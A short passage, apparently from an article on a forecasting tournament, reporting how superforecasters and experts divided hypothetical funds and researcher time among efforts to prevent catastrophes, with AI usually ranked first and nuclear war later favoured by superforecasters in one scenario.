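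The tournament's superforecasters and experts disagreed about the probability of AI catastrophe but agreed on some priorities. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The organizers also asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. The experts again put AI first, but by the end of the tournament the superforecasters gave more to preventing nuclear war than to AI.
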